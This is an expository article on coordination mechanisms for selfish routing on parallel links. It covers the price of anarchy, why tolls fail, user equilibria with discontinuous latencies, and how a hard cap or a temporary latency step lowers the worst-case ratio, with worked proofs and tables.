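# Coordination mechanisms for selfish routing: capping and freezing link flows to improve equilibria

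## Selfish routing, its price of anarchy and the rules for modifying links

Selfish routing is a model of congested traffic in which every user, such as a driver in a city or a packet in a communication network, takes the quickest route available given everyone else's routes. A driver who joins a busy road slows down everyone already on it but has no reason to weigh that harm, so total travel time is usually higher than under the best pattern a planner could impose. The economist Arthur Pigou discussed the problem in 1920. In 1999 the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring such losses by the worst-case ratio of the cost of an equilibrium to the cost of the optimum, now called the price of anarchy.

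A coordination mechanism aims to lower the price of anarchy. Before the amount of traffic is known, a designer raises the travel time on some links or caps their flow, in the hope that users will then spread over the network in a way that reduces total travel time. The delay that the designer adds counts toward this total. It is far from obvious that such changes can help, and on networks of parallel links they never do if travel times vary continuously with flow.

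### Flows, latencies and Pigou's network

In the model, an amount of traffic r, called the demand, must travel through a network of links from a source to a destination. Each user controls a negligible share of the traffic, so the traffic can be treated as a fluid. A flow f divides the demand among the paths from source to destination, and f_e is the total flow on link e. Each link e has a nondecreasing latency function ℓ_e(x), which gives the travel time on the link when it carries flow x. The cost of a flow is its total latency, the sum of f_e · ℓ_e(f_e) over all links.

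An optimal flow has the least cost among all flows that carry the demand. In a Nash flow no user can shorten their own trip by switching route. Transport researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium, after J. G. Wardrop's 1952 work on road traffic. When latencies are continuous, all paths used by a Nash flow have the same latency L and no unused path is quicker, so the cost of the flow is r · L.

Pigou's example has two parallel links and a demand of 1. Link 1 has latency x when it carries flow x, and link 2 always has latency 1. Link 1 is never slower than link 2, so in the Nash flow all traffic takes link 1, and the total latency is 1. The marginal cost of a link is the derivative of x · ℓ(x), the rate at which total latency grows as flow enters, including the delay that new traffic causes to others. In an optimal flow, all links in use have the same marginal cost, since otherwise shifting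 a little traffic would reduce the total latency. The marginal costs here are 2x and 1, which are equal at x = 1/2. The optimal flow therefore sends half of the traffic over each link, with a total latency of 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/4. The ratio of the Nash flow's total latency to the optimal total is 4/3.

It depends on the demand. Up to r = 1/2 the Nash flow and the optimal flow both put everything on link 1, and nothing is lost. Past that point the optimum sends every additional user to link 2 and costs r − 1/4, while the Nash flow stays on link 1 and costs r², until at r = 1 link 1 has become as slow as link 2. From there on everybody's trip lasts 1, the ratio is r/(r − 1/4), and it drifts back towards 1. The price of anarchy, written PoA, takes the worst demand:

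PoA = max over r > 0 of C_N(r) / C_opt(r),

where C_N(r) is the cost of the Nash flow and C_opt(r) that of the optimal flow.

Four thirds is also the worst that can happen on any network whatever, provided that the latencies are affine, that is, of the form ax + b with a, b ≥ 0. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved this in 2002. Mehlhorn (2010), in *Selfish Routing*, a set of lecture slides, gives a short argument for two links, and its steps carry over to any network. Let f be the Nash flow and f* the optimal flow for the same demand. Hold every link's latency at the value it has under f. At those latencies the Nash flow uses only quickest paths, so rerouting the demand as in f* cannot lower the total:

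C(f) ≤ Σ ℓ_e(f_e) · f*_e = C(f*) + Σ (ℓ_e(f_e) − ℓ_e(f*_e)) · f*_e.

For an affine link, the last term equals a_e · (f_e − f*_e) · f*_e. The product (f_e − y) · y is largest at y = f_e/2, so the term is at most a_e · f_e²/4, which is at most a quarter of link e's contribution to C(f). Summing over the links gives C(f) ≤ C(f*) + C(f)/4, so C(f) ≤ 4/3 · C(f*).

The price of anarchy is higher for steeper latency functions. It is about 1.63 for quadratic latencies and about 1.90 for cubic ones. If x^p replaces x in Pigou's network, the optimal cost at demand 1 tends to 0 as p grows while the Nash cost stays at 1, so the ratio grows without bound. Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, showed that for any reasonable class of latency functions the worst ratio occurs on parallel links, and that two links suffice if the class contains the constants.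 Parallel links are therefore a reasonable place to begin.

### A network with two rising latencies

The example network has latencies x on link 1 and 1 + x/9 on link 2. It is less extreme than Pigou's network, where the latency of link 2 is constant. Both relate to a family of networks with latencies x and 1 + x/q, where the slope ratio q is the slope of link 1 divided by the slope of link 2. The example network has q = 9, and Pigou's network is the limit as q goes to infinity. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) uses this family to prove limits on what any mechanism can do.

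The optimum starts to use link 2 when the marginal cost of link 1, which is 2x, reaches 1, and that happens at demand 1/2. The Nash flow waits until the latency of link 1 itself reaches 1, at demand 1. From r = 1/2 on the optimum puts (9 + 2r)/20 on link 1 and costs

C_opt(r) = (r² + 9r − 9/4)/10.

The Nash flow costs r² up to demand 1. Beyond that it puts (9 + r)/10 on link 1 and costs (r² + 9r)/10.

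| Demand r | Nash flow on link 1 | Nash cost | Optimal flow on link 1 | Optimal cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.525 | 0.506 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.775 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 0.65 | 1.975 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 19 | 1.45 | 18.775 | 1.01 |

The ratio peaks at r = 1, where it is 1/(31/40) = 40/31, about 1.29. At every higher demand, the total latency of the Nash flow exceeds the optimum by 9/40, so the ratio falls toward 1 as the total grows. For general q, the ratio at demand 1 is (4 + 4q)/(4 + 3q), which is 1.2 at q = 2 and approaches 4/3 as q grows. A large ratio therefore requires a second link that is much less sensitive to traffic than the first, and a demand at which users are just about to start using it.

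Brun and Doncel, in *On the Inefficiency of Atomic Splittable Routing Games over Parallel Links*, recount that with affine latencies the ratio of equilibrium to optimal total latency, as a function of demand, has finitely many local peaks, each at a demand where the set of links in use changes. They also cite evidence that real traffic is usually far from the worst case, including an analysis of commuting students in Singapore whose route choices were close to optimal. A coordination mechanism that lowers the price of anarchy therefore improves the ratio at the worst demand, but its gain at the demands that occur on most days may be small or even negative.

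### What the designer may do

*Coordination mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati, 2004) introduced these rules and compared them with online algorithms, which must act before they have seen their whole input. The first application was scheduling, where each user brings one job to one of m identical machines and wants it to finish early. If the machines run their jobs in random order, the worst equilibrium can finish later than the best schedule by a factor that grows slowly with m. If the designer instead fixes suitable priority rules for every machine before any job arrives, the factor is at most 4/3 − 1/(3m).

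For routing, the designer replaces each latency function ℓ_e by a modified function ℓ̂_e with ℓ̂_e(x) ≥ ℓ_e(x) for every x. An adversary then picks the demand r. The users settle into a Nash flow for the modified latencies, and Ĉ_N(r) denotes the cost of the worst such flow, with the added delay included. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga call the resulting measure the engineered price of anarchy:

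ePoA = max over r > 0 of Ĉ_N(r) / C_opt(r),

where C_opt(r) is still the optimal cost under the original latencies.

Each of these conditions keeps the problem from becoming trivial. The designer may only raise latencies, because slowing traffic is cheap, while speeding it up takes construction. A designer who could lower them at will would set them all to zero.

Demand must be unknown, because a designer who knew it could enforce the optimum at no loss. Suppose that demand in the example network is known to be 1. A cap of 0.55 on link 1, meaning an infinite latency above that flow, pushes the remaining 0.45 onto link 2, and the total latency at equilibrium is 0.775, which is optimal. If demand is 10 instead, the same cap forces 9.45 onto link 2, and the total latency is 19.675, compared with 19 in the unmodified network. Removing a link is the crudest modification of this type, and Christodoulou,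 Koutsoupias and Nanavati note that a removal that fixes a network at one level of demand can make matters much worse at another.

The denominator must remain the original optimum, because otherwise the designer could improve the ratio by making the optimum worse. In Pigou's network, suppose the designer raises the latency of link 1 from x to 1 for flows x up to 1 and leaves it unchanged above that. Every trip then has latency 1 at equilibrium, and no routing does better under the new latencies, so the ratio to the new optimum would be 1. But at demand 1/10 the change raises the total latency from 1/100 to 1/10, so the ratio to the original optimum is 10.

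A further rule is that the latency of a link may depend only on the flow on that link. As Christodoulou and colleagues (2012) point out, the game would otherwise be trivial on parallel links. The designer could add up the flows on all the links to get the demand r, then make each link's latency infinite above its optimal share for that r. Only the optimal flow would have finite latency, and ePoA would be 1. Such a rule amounts to central control and would need communicating sensors on every road. A local rule needs only a counter at the entrance of one link, but it has to work without knowing the total demand, since a flow of 0.55 on link 1 could mean a total demand of 0.55 or of 10.

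The goal is a low ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost because no single set of latency functions minimises the equilibrium cost at every demand, just as no online algorithm is best on every input. Dividing by the optimum also puts small and large demands on the same scale.

The 2004 work studied routing mainly for a known number of players, each with a non-negligible effect. In the 2009 journal version of *Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati call the case of unknown traffic an interesting question but do not address it. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga then studied it for parallel links with affine latencies.

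### Why tolls do not solve the problem

The textbook remedy for congestion is to charge each user of a link a toll equal to the delay they cause to the others on it, which at flow x is x · ℓ′(x). If users minimise travel time plus toll, the Nash flow is the optimal flow of the original network, which minimises total travel time excluding tolls. For an affine link with travel time ax + b, the toll is ax, so users respond to 2ax + b. The designer does not need to know the demand, since the toll can vary with the flow on the link.

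Marginal-cost tolls can increase the total cost if the tolls are counted in it. In Pigou's network the tolled latencies are 2x and 1. At any demand r up to 1/2, everyone takes link 1, which is optimal even without tolls, but the total with tolls is 2r² against an optimum of r², a ratio of 2. From r = 1/2 on, each user's latency plus toll is 1, so the ratio is r/(r − 1/4). At r = 1 it is 4/3, the same as without tolls. Mehlhorn lists marginal-cost pricing as a non-solution.

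*How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) proves that on every network with affine latencies, not only Pigou's, marginal-cost tolls never reduce the sum of latency and toll. The proof takes the untolled Nash flow f at demand r, in which each trip has latency L, and halves the flow on every link. Each link's latency plus toll is then 2a · (f_e/2) + b = a · f_e + b, which equals its untolled latency under f. So f/2 is a Nash flow of the tolled network at demand r/2, and each trip's latency plus toll is L. Raising the demand back to r cannot lower this sum at equilibrium, so it is at least L for each user of the tolled network at demand r.

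Whether this objection to tolls is fair depends on what happens to the money. If the authority returns it to the users in some form, the toll is a transfer and only travel time should count. Cole and colleagues had in mind cases where a refund is impractical, or where the "tax" is something that cannot be refunded, such as time. Coordination mechanisms belong to the second kind. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati compare them to traffic lights, in contrast to tolls, and the time drivers spend waiting at a red light cannot be refunded.

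### Continuous modifications cannot help on parallel links

On parallel links, no continuous modification of the latencies, including marginal-cost latencies, lowers the price of anarchy at any demand. Christodoulou and colleagues (2012) prove this with a lemma. Let the original latencies be continuous and non-decreasing, and let f̂ be a Nash flow for the modified latencies at demand r. If each modified latency ℓ̂_i is continuous at the flow f̂_i that link i carries, then ePoA(r) ≥ PoA(r).

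The proof compares f̂ with the Nash flow f of the original network at the same demand. If the two coincide there is nothing to show, since the modified latencies are at least as high. If they differ, some link j carries more flow than before, f̂_j > f_j, because both flows add up to r. Continuity makes all links in use under f̂ equally slow, so every user pays the modified latency of link j, and

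Ĉ_N(r) ≥ r · ℓ̂_j(f̂_j) ≥ r · ℓ_j(f̂_j) ≥ r · ℓ_j(f_j) ≥ C_N(r).

The second step holds because latencies may only rise, and the third because ℓ_j is non-decreasing. The last step holds because no link, used or unused, has latency below the common latency L in the original Nash flow, and C_N(r) = r · L. The link that gains traffic is therefore at least as slow as before, and all traffic ends up with that link's travel time.

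The lemma requires continuity only at the links' equilibrium flows, so a jump at any other flow does not help at that demand. To improve on the original Nash flow at demand r, the designer must put at least one link exactly at a jump when the total demand is r. To improve on it over a range of demands, some link must stay at a jump as the demand moves through the range. A hard cap has this effect. In Pigou's network, a cap of 1/2 on link 1 brings the ratio down to 1 at every demand.

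The proof covers only parallel links, where each route is a single link and more traffic on a route therefore never shortens the trip. In a general network, routes can share links, so a trip can become shorter even though more users make it, because traffic has left some of the shared links. Cole and colleagues give a counterexample in Braess's network, where a free shortcut makes everyone slower. At demand 1, a constant tax on the shortcut, which is a continuous modification, lowers the cost from 2 to 3/2.

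Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms*, cite the lemma to explain why their thresholds for general networks have to be discontinuous. This is correct for the worst case over all networks, because no continuous modification improves Pigou's network. But a continuous modification may well help in a particular network with shared links.

### Equilibrium when latencies jump

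When latencies jump, there may be no Nash flow in the ordinary sense, which is a flow satisfying Wardrop's condition. In Pigou's network with a cap of 1/2 on link 1 and demand 1, no such flow exists. If link 1 carries less than 1/2, it is faster than link 2, so users on link 2 would switch. If it carries more, its latency is infinite, so its users would switch to link 2. At exactly 1/2, the latencies are 1/2 and 1, but Wardrop's condition requires all links in use to have the same latency.

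Common sense nevertheless picks out the flow with 1/2 on each link as stable. A user on link 2 envies those on link 1 but gains nothing by joining them, since one more user would push the flow past the cap. The notion of user equilibrium builds this into the definition. David Bernstein and Tony Smith introduced it in 1994, in *Equilibria for Networks with Lower Semicontinuous Costs*, with step-function congestion tolls in mind. For parallel links, a flow f is a user equilibrium if for every link i in use and every other link j

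ℓ_i(f_i) ≤ lim inf, as ε ↓ 0, of ℓ_j(f_j + ε).

A user thus compares their present latency with the latency they would have after moving to link j, which would then carry slightly more flow. In a general network, users compare paths instead of links, with ε units of flow shifted from the current path to the new one. If latencies are continuous, the condition reduces to Wardrop's.

The proof of the lemma fails because the definition allows users to have different travel times. In the example network with a demand of 1, a cap of 0.55 on link 1 gives its users a travel time of 0.55 and the users of link 2 a travel time of 1.05. The average is far below the travel time of 1 that everyone had without the cap, but the 45% of users on link 2 are slightly worse off.

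A user equilibrium need not exist when latency functions have arbitrary jumps, and whether one exists can depend on the latency at the jump itself. If the cap in Pigou's network makes the latency of link 1 infinite at a flow of exactly 1/2, and not only above it, then no flow is stable at demand 1. When link 1 carries less than 1/2, users of link 2 can gain by switching to it, and when it carries 1/2 or more, everyone on it wants to leave. Requiring latency functions to be lower semicontinuous avoids this problem. For a non-decreasing function, this means taking the lower of the two values at a jump. Bernstein and Smith showed that user equilibria then exist under fairly general conditions, which the mechanisms of Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga meet.

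For parallel links with non-decreasing latencies there is a short argument. Among all ways of splitting the demand, choose one that minimises the potential

Φ(f) = Σ ∫₀^{f_i} ℓ_i(x) dx,

assuming that the caps leave room for the whole demand. Shifting a tiny amount ε from link i to link j raises Φ by about ε times the latency of j just above f_j, and lowers it by about ε times the latency of i just below f_i. Since Φ is at its minimum, the latency of i just below f_i is at most the latency of j just above f_j. Lower semicontinuity makes the latency of i at f_i equal to its value just below, and what remains is precisely the condition for a user equilibrium.

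Under an older, stricter definition by Stella Dafermos, no sufficiently small group of users can gain by moving together. The two definitions are equivalent when latencies are non-decreasing, because a group that moves to a link experiences at least as much latency there as a single user would.

There may still be several equilibria with different costs. Suppose link 1 of Pigou's network has latency x up to a flow of 1/2 and latency 1 from there up to a flow of 1. At demand 1, an even split is a user equilibrium with cost 3/4, because anyone who moves from link 2 to link 1 still has latency 1. But putting everyone on link 1 is also a user equilibrium, with cost 1. Since ePoA counts the worst equilibrium, the modification gives no improvement at that demand. *Improving the Price of Anarchy via Predictions in Parallel-Link Networks* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues, 2025) excludes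 such cases by requiring modified latencies to be strictly increasing, which makes the equilibrium flow on every link unique.

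## Two links with a hard cap on one of them

On two parallel links with affine latencies, a cap on one link is enough to lower the worst ratio from 4/3 to 5/4. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga presented this mechanism at a conference in 2011 and published it in a journal in 2014. The cap keeps link 1 at a jump for every demand above a certain level, as the lemma on continuous modifications requires.

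Link 1 is the link that is quicker when empty. Its latency is a₁x + b₁, and that of link 2 is a₂x + b₂, with b₁ < b₂. Without any intervention, users start to take link 2 at the demand

r₂ = (b₂ − b₁)/a₁,

because link 1 is then as slow as an empty link 2. The designer chooses a cut-off R and compares it with the slope ratio q = a₁/a₂. If q ≤ R, the designer changes nothing. If q > R, the designer caps link 1 at half of r₂:

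ℓ̂₁(x) = ℓ₁(x) for x ≤ r₂/2, and ℓ̂₁(x) = ∞ for x > r₂/2.

The latency of link 2 stays the same in both cases. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga define the efficiency of a link as λ = 1/a and call link 2 super-efficient if λ₂ > R · λ₁, which is the same as q > R. Mehlhorn uses the inverse ratio a₂/a₁ in his slides, so his cut-off of 1/4 corresponds to R = 4.

### Why users take the second link too late

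As in the example network, the optimal flow on any two links starts to use link 2 at demand r₂/2, half the demand at which the Nash flow does. This is because the marginal cost of link 1, 2a₁x + b₁, rises twice as fast as its latency.

The factor of two also holds on larger networks. Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019), in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand*, prove that on any network with affine latencies and a single origin and destination, halving the Nash flow for demand 2r gives an optimal flow for demand r. A Nash flow minimises the sum over all links of the area under the latency function. For a link with latency ℓ(x) = ax + b and flow x, this area is ax²/2 + bx = 2 · (x/2) · ℓ(x/2), which is twice the total latency on that link when it carries half the flow. Halving a flow that minimises the summed areas at demand 2r therefore gives a flow that minimises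 total latency at demand r.

How much the late start raises the total cost depends on q. Every two-link network can be reduced to one with latencies x and 1 + x/q, so a bound for this family holds for all two-link networks. Subtracting b₁ from both latencies lowers the cost of every routing at demand r by b₁ · r, so the Nash and optimal flows do not change and the ratio of Nash cost to optimal cost does not decrease. Measuring flow in units of r₂ and latency in units of b₂ − b₁ then gives x and 1 + x/q. In these units, users start to take link 2 at demand 1, and the optimal flow uses it from demand 1/2.

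Up to demand 1/2, all traffic belongs on link 1. Let y = r − 1/2 be the demand beyond that point. The total latency then depends on where this additional traffic goes:

- If all of it takes link 1, as in the Nash flow up to demand 1, the total is 1/4 + y + y².
- If all of it takes link 2, as under the cap, the total is 1/4 + y + y²/q.
- In the optimal flow, the total is 1/4 + y + y²/(q + 1).

The first two terms are the same in every case because both links have a marginal cost of 1 at demand 1/2. The quadratic term reflects how fast the marginal cost rises from there. The optimal flow keeps the marginal costs equal by sending q/(q + 1) of the additional traffic over link 2 and the rest over link 1. When the links have the same slope (q = 1), the optimal flow splits the additional traffic evenly, and keeping all traffic on link 1 until demand 1 raises the total cost by at most a seventh over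 the optimum. When q = 9, nine tenths of the additional traffic should be on link 2, but the Nash flow sends none there until demand 1. The cap errs in the other direction by sending all of the additional traffic over link 2, but this error is small if q is large.

### Proof of the bound

Suppose first that q ≤ R, so that the designer does nothing. Between demand 1/2 and demand 1, the Nash flow costs r² and the optimal flow costs less by y² · q/(q + 1). The saving as a share of the Nash cost is

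(y/r)² · q/(q + 1),

and it grows with demand, since y/r = 1 − 1/(2r). Beyond demand 1, the Nash flow uses both links and its cost exceeds the optimum by the constant q/(4(q + 1)), while both costs keep growing. The ratio therefore peaks at demand 1, where the saving is a share q/(4(q + 1)) of the Nash cost. Hence

PoA = 1/(1 − q/(4(q + 1))) = (4 + 4q)/(4 + 3q) ≤ (4 + 4R)/(4 + 3R),

because the expression increases with q. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025) write the same peak as 1 + 1/(4a + 3), where a = 1/q.

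Now suppose that q > R and link 1 has a cap of 1/2. When demand exceeds 1/2, the flow with 1/2 on link 1 and y on link 2 is a user equilibrium, for the same reason as in Pigou's network with a cap. It is the only one, because if link 1 had room to spare, users of link 2 would move there. This uniqueness depends on the simple network. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, found that capacities can produce several equilibria in general, some of them far from efficient.

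Nobody ever experiences the infinite latency, so the mechanism adds no delay of its own. Its only cost is that the traffic is badly divided. The ratio to the optimum is

ePoA(r) = (1/4 + y + y²/q)/(1/4 + y + y²/(q + 1)).

The first two terms are equal, so the ratio is below that of the quadratic terms alone, which is (q + 1)/q = 1 + 1/q. Since q > R, this is less than 1 + 1/R. Together, the two cases prove that

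ePoA ≤ max{(4 + 4R)/(4 + 3R), 1 + 1/R}.

### Choosing the cut-off

The first expression increases with R and the second decreases, so the best choice of R makes them equal. Writing the first as 1 + R/(4 + 3R) and setting it equal to the second gives R² = 3R + 4, whose only positive solution is R = 4. Both expressions then equal 5/4.

| Cut-off R | Bound without a cap (q ≤ R) | Bound with a cap (q > R) | Guarantee |
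|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.200 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 1.231 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 4 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 1.250 |
| 5 | 1.263 | 1.200 | 1.263 |
| 7 | 1.280 | 1.143 | 1.280 |
| 10 | 1.294 | 1.100 | 1.294 |

A cut-off of 3 gives no better guarantee than leaving every network uncapped, and a smaller cut-off gives a worse one. At q = 2, the ratio is at most 1.2 without a cap but can approach 1.5 with one. Large cut-offs are safer because the guarantee stays below 4/3 however large R is.

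The guarantee of 5/4 is the worst case over all networks, and most networks do better. With R = 4, a network with q = 9 has a ratio below 1.112 at every demand, and one with q = 100 stays within 1% of the optimum. The worst networks have q close to 4. Moving the cap does not help them, because at very high demand almost all the traffic is on link 2 wherever the cap is set, and the ratio tends to 1 + 1/q. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga use this fact in their lower bound for general mechanisms. At q = 4 the limit is 5/4, the same as the peak without a cap, so no permanent cap on link 1 can guarantee a ratio below 5/4 there.

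The cut-off of 4 is right for networks where link 1 takes no time when empty. If b₁ is positive, the rule can do harm. Take latencies 1 + x and 2 + x/5, so that q = 5. Without a cap the worst ratio is 48/43, about 1.12, because the fixed travel time of 1 on every trip dilutes the loss. The rule nevertheless imposes a cap, and the ratio climbs towards 1.2 at high demand. The theorem still holds, since 1.2 is below 5/4, but the network would have been better off without the mechanism. Repeating the calculation with b₁ included shows that a cap lowers the worst ratio only if

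q > 4b₂/(b₂ − b₁),

which is 8 in this network and 4 when b₁ = 0. A designer who knows the latency functions can use this cut-off instead.

The proof relies on the links being parallel and the latencies affine. In 2026, Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues wrote that positive results for mechanisms that must handle any demand without a forecast were still limited to parallel links.

### The cap in Pigou's network and in the example network

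In Pigou's network q is infinite, so the rule imposes the cap of 1/2 for every R. The ratio is then 1 at every demand, because the optimal flow also sends all traffic above 1/2 over link 2. The cap thus removes the entire loss in Pigou's network, which is the worst case for selfish routing with affine latencies.

The example network, with latencies x and 1 + x/9, also has its cap at 1/2, since 9 > 4. Above demand 1/2 the capped network costs

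1/4 + y + y²/9 = (r² + 8r − 2)/9.

| Demand r | Optimal cost | Cost without cap | Ratio | Cost with cap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.506 | 0.563 | 1.111 | 0.507 | 1.001 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 1 | 1.290 | 0.778 | 1.004 |
| 2 | 1.975 | 2.2 | 1.114 | 2 | 1.013 |
| 5 | 6.775 | 7 | 1.033 | 7 | 1.033 |
| 10 | 18.775 | 19 | 1.012 | 19.778 | 1.053 |
| 100 | 1,089.775 | 1,090 | 1.0002 | 1,199.778 | 1.101 |

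At demand 1, where selfish routing is at its worst, the cap of 0.5 removes nearly all of the loss because it is only slightly below the optimal flow on link 1, which is 0.55. The optimal flow grows to 1.45 at demand 10 and 10.45 at demand 100, while the cap stays at 0.5, so the ratio with the cap rises steadily and tends to 10/9, about 1.111.

### The loss at high demand

The cap does harm once demand exceeds 5. Above demand 1/2, the capped network's total latency is y²/90 above the optimum. From demand 1 on, the unmodified network's total latency is always 9/40 above it. The two are equal when y² = 81/4, so y = 4.5 and r = 5. For two links in general, the same calculation gives a break-even demand of (q + 1)/2 times r₂. The flatter the second link's latency function, the higher the break-even demand, and in Pigou's network the cap never does harm.

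At any demand above 1/2, the cap lengthens the trip for users of link 2 and shortens it for users of link 1. At demand 5, everyone's trip would take 1.4 without the cap. With the cap, 0.5 units of traffic have a trip of 0.5, a total saving of 0.45, and the other 4.5 units have a trip of 1.5, a total loss of 0.45. At higher demands, the total loss exceeds the total saving. At demand 100, only one user in 200 benefits.

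In the example network, the cap's largest saving in total latency is 2/9, which occurs only at demand 1. At demand 100, the cap adds about 110. The engineered price of anarchy still improves, from 40/31 without the cap to 10/9 with it, because it divides each loss by the optimal cost at the same demand.

The cap causes all of the loss at high demand. Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017) prove in *When is selfish routing bad?* that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both light and heavy traffic on every network with polynomial latencies, including affine ones. So without a cap, the equilibrium in heavy traffic would be close to the optimum.

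How much this matters depends on the demand a network usually carries, and at least one calculation suggests it could matter a good deal. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues computed the ratio for the road network of Sioux Falls, a standard test case in transport research, using published delay functions. The ratio was exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips per hour, then rose, and later fell back towards 1. At the median traffic reported for the city, about 360,000 trips per hour, it was 1.005 and already falling. In the example network, the ratio without a cap falls to 1.005 at a demand of about 17, where the cap raises it to 1.07. The comparison is loose, since Sioux Falls has many routes and much steeper latencies, but it shows how a network's ordinary demand can be beyond the break-even point, where a cap raises the ratio.

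The cap is easier to justify if the designer knows an upper limit on demand. For demand of at most 5, the capped example network's ratio never exceeds 1.034, and the network never does worse than it would without the cap. If demand has no known limit, the cap brings a large relative gain around the demand where users would start to take link 2, but a permanent loss of up to a factor 1 + 1/q in heavy traffic.

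The loss occurs because the cap raises the latency of link 1 to infinity, which keeps users off it even when link 2 is far slower. A permanent rise in latency need not have this effect if it is finite. Wang, Yeh and Chen (2016) showed in *An Improved Tax Scheme for Selfish Routing* that a step that stays in place at all higher demands can achieve 1.192 on two links.

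## Two links with a temporary rise in latency

Like the cap, a finite rise in the latency of link 1 pushes users to link 2 at moderate demand, but it stops once link 2 is slow enough. On two links with affine latencies, this lowers the guarantee from the cap's 5/4 to 1.192. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga prove that a broad class of mechanisms cannot get below 1.191. Mehlhorn already had the bound of 1.192 when he presented the design in his 2010 lecture, but the best lower bound he knew then was 1.02.

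The designer leaves link 2 alone and gives link 1 the latency

ℓ̂₁(x) = ℓ₁(x) for x ≤ x₁,
ℓ̂₁(x) = ℓ₁(x₂) for x₁ < x ≤ x₂,
ℓ̂₁(x) = ℓ₁(x) for x > x₂.

When the flow reaches x₁, the latency jumps to the value it would normally have at x₂. It stays there until the flow reaches x₂, then follows the original function again. Here "temporary" refers to flow, not time. The thresholds satisfy r₂/2 ≤ x₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ x₂, where r₂ is the demand at which users would start to take link 2 without intervention.

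In the units of the previous section, the latencies are x and 1 + x/q and r₂ is 1, so the raised latency is x₂. A design for this family also works when link 1 takes some time to cross even when empty, because adding a fixed travel time to every trip lowers the relevant ratios.

### The equilibrium as demand grows

Up to demand x₁, everybody takes link 1, as they would without the mechanism. This is optimal up to demand 1/2 and increasingly wasteful after that.

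At demand x₁, the flow on link 1 freezes. One more user on link 1 would face a latency of x₂, while link 2 is empty and takes only 1. New users therefore choose link 2, which slows down as it fills. At a demand called r*, its latency reaches x₂:

1 + (r* − x₁)/q = x₂.

Once the designer has fixed x₁, this equation relates r* to x₂, so choosing the length of the freeze also determines the height of the step.

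Just above r*, some users find link 1 no worse than link 2 and enter it. Its flow now exceeds x₁, so the latency jumps to x₂ for everyone on it, including those who had a quick trip until then. Both links now have latency x₂. Further traffic goes to link 1, where latency is flat, since link 2 would get slower with every new user. This continues until link 1 carries x₂, at demand

r** = r* − x₁ + x₂.

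At r** the two original latencies are equal, so the equilibrium is the ordinary Nash flow, and it remains so at all higher demands.

Unlike the cap, the step causes real delay, because between r* and r** users of link 1 spend longer on it than its traffic requires.

### The two demands at which the ratio peaks

On two links, moving traffic away from the optimal split costs an amount that grows with the square of the error. If link 1 carries f instead of its optimal flow f*, and both links have their original latencies, the total latency exceeds the optimum by

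(1 + 1/q) · (f − f*)².

The ratio first peaks at demand x₁, when link 1 carries more than its optimal flow. As demand grows further, link 1's flow stays at x₁ while its optimal flow increases. The ratio falls to 1 when the two flows are equal, then rises again as link 1 carries less than the optimum.

At r* the total latency jumps by x₁ · (x₂ − x₁), because every user of link 1 moves from a latency of x₁ to one of x₂. This produces the second peak, immediately above r*. Between r* and r**, each trip takes x₂ while the average trip in the optimal flow gets longer, so the ratio falls. Beyond r** it is the ratio of the unmodified network, which also falls. The worst ratio is therefore the larger of two terms:

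ePoA = max{ ℓ₁(x₁) · x₁ / C_opt(x₁), ℓ₂(r* − x₁) · r* / C_opt(r*) }.

For latencies x and 1 + x/q, the first term is x₁²/C_opt(x₁) and the second is x₂ · r*/C_opt(r*).

### Choosing the thresholds

The first term depends only on x₁ and increases with it. The second term decreases with x₁, because a larger flow on link 1 leaves less traffic on link 2 at demand r*, so the step can be lower. Freezing link 1 early therefore makes the first peak small and the second one large.

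For a given x₁, the second term also depends on r*, and neither extreme is good. If r* is close to 1, the freeze ends where the optimal flow is still much cheaper than a trip of length 1 for everyone. If r* is very large, link 2 has absorbed nearly all the traffic by itself, and the term approaches 1 + 1/q, which is the loss under a permanent cap. The best value in between is

r* = (q + √(q² + 4q · x₁ · (q − x₁))) / (4x₁).

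With this choice of r*, the designer sets x₁ so that the two terms are equal. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga could not solve the resulting equations explicitly, but a solution can be found numerically in a few rounds of trial and error.

### The example network

In the example network, with latencies x and 1 + x/9, the two terms are equal at x₁ ≈ 0.705. This gives r* ≈ 9.24, x₂ ≈ 1.95 and r** ≈ 10.49. Both peaks are then about 1.083, compared with 1.111 for the cap and 1.290 for the unmodified network.

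| Demand r | Ratio, no change | Ratio, cap at 0.5 | Ratio, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.705 | 1.083 | 1.001 | 1.083 |
| 1 | 1.290 | 1.004 | 1.035 |
| 2 | 1.114 | 1.013 | 1.002 |
| 5 | 1.033 | 1.033 | 1.010 |
| just below 9.24 | 1.014 | 1.051 | 1.030 |
| just above 9.24 | 1.014 | 1.051 | 1.083 |
| 10 | 1.012 | 1.053 | 1.038 |
| 100 | 1.0002 | 1.101 | 1.0002 |

Replacing the cap's infinite latency with a finite step, while still freezing link 1 at 0.5, lowers the worst ratio from 1.111 to 1.094. The first peak is then 1, so the designer can freeze link 1 later. Moving x₁ from 0.5 to 0.705 lowers the worst ratio further, to 1.083.

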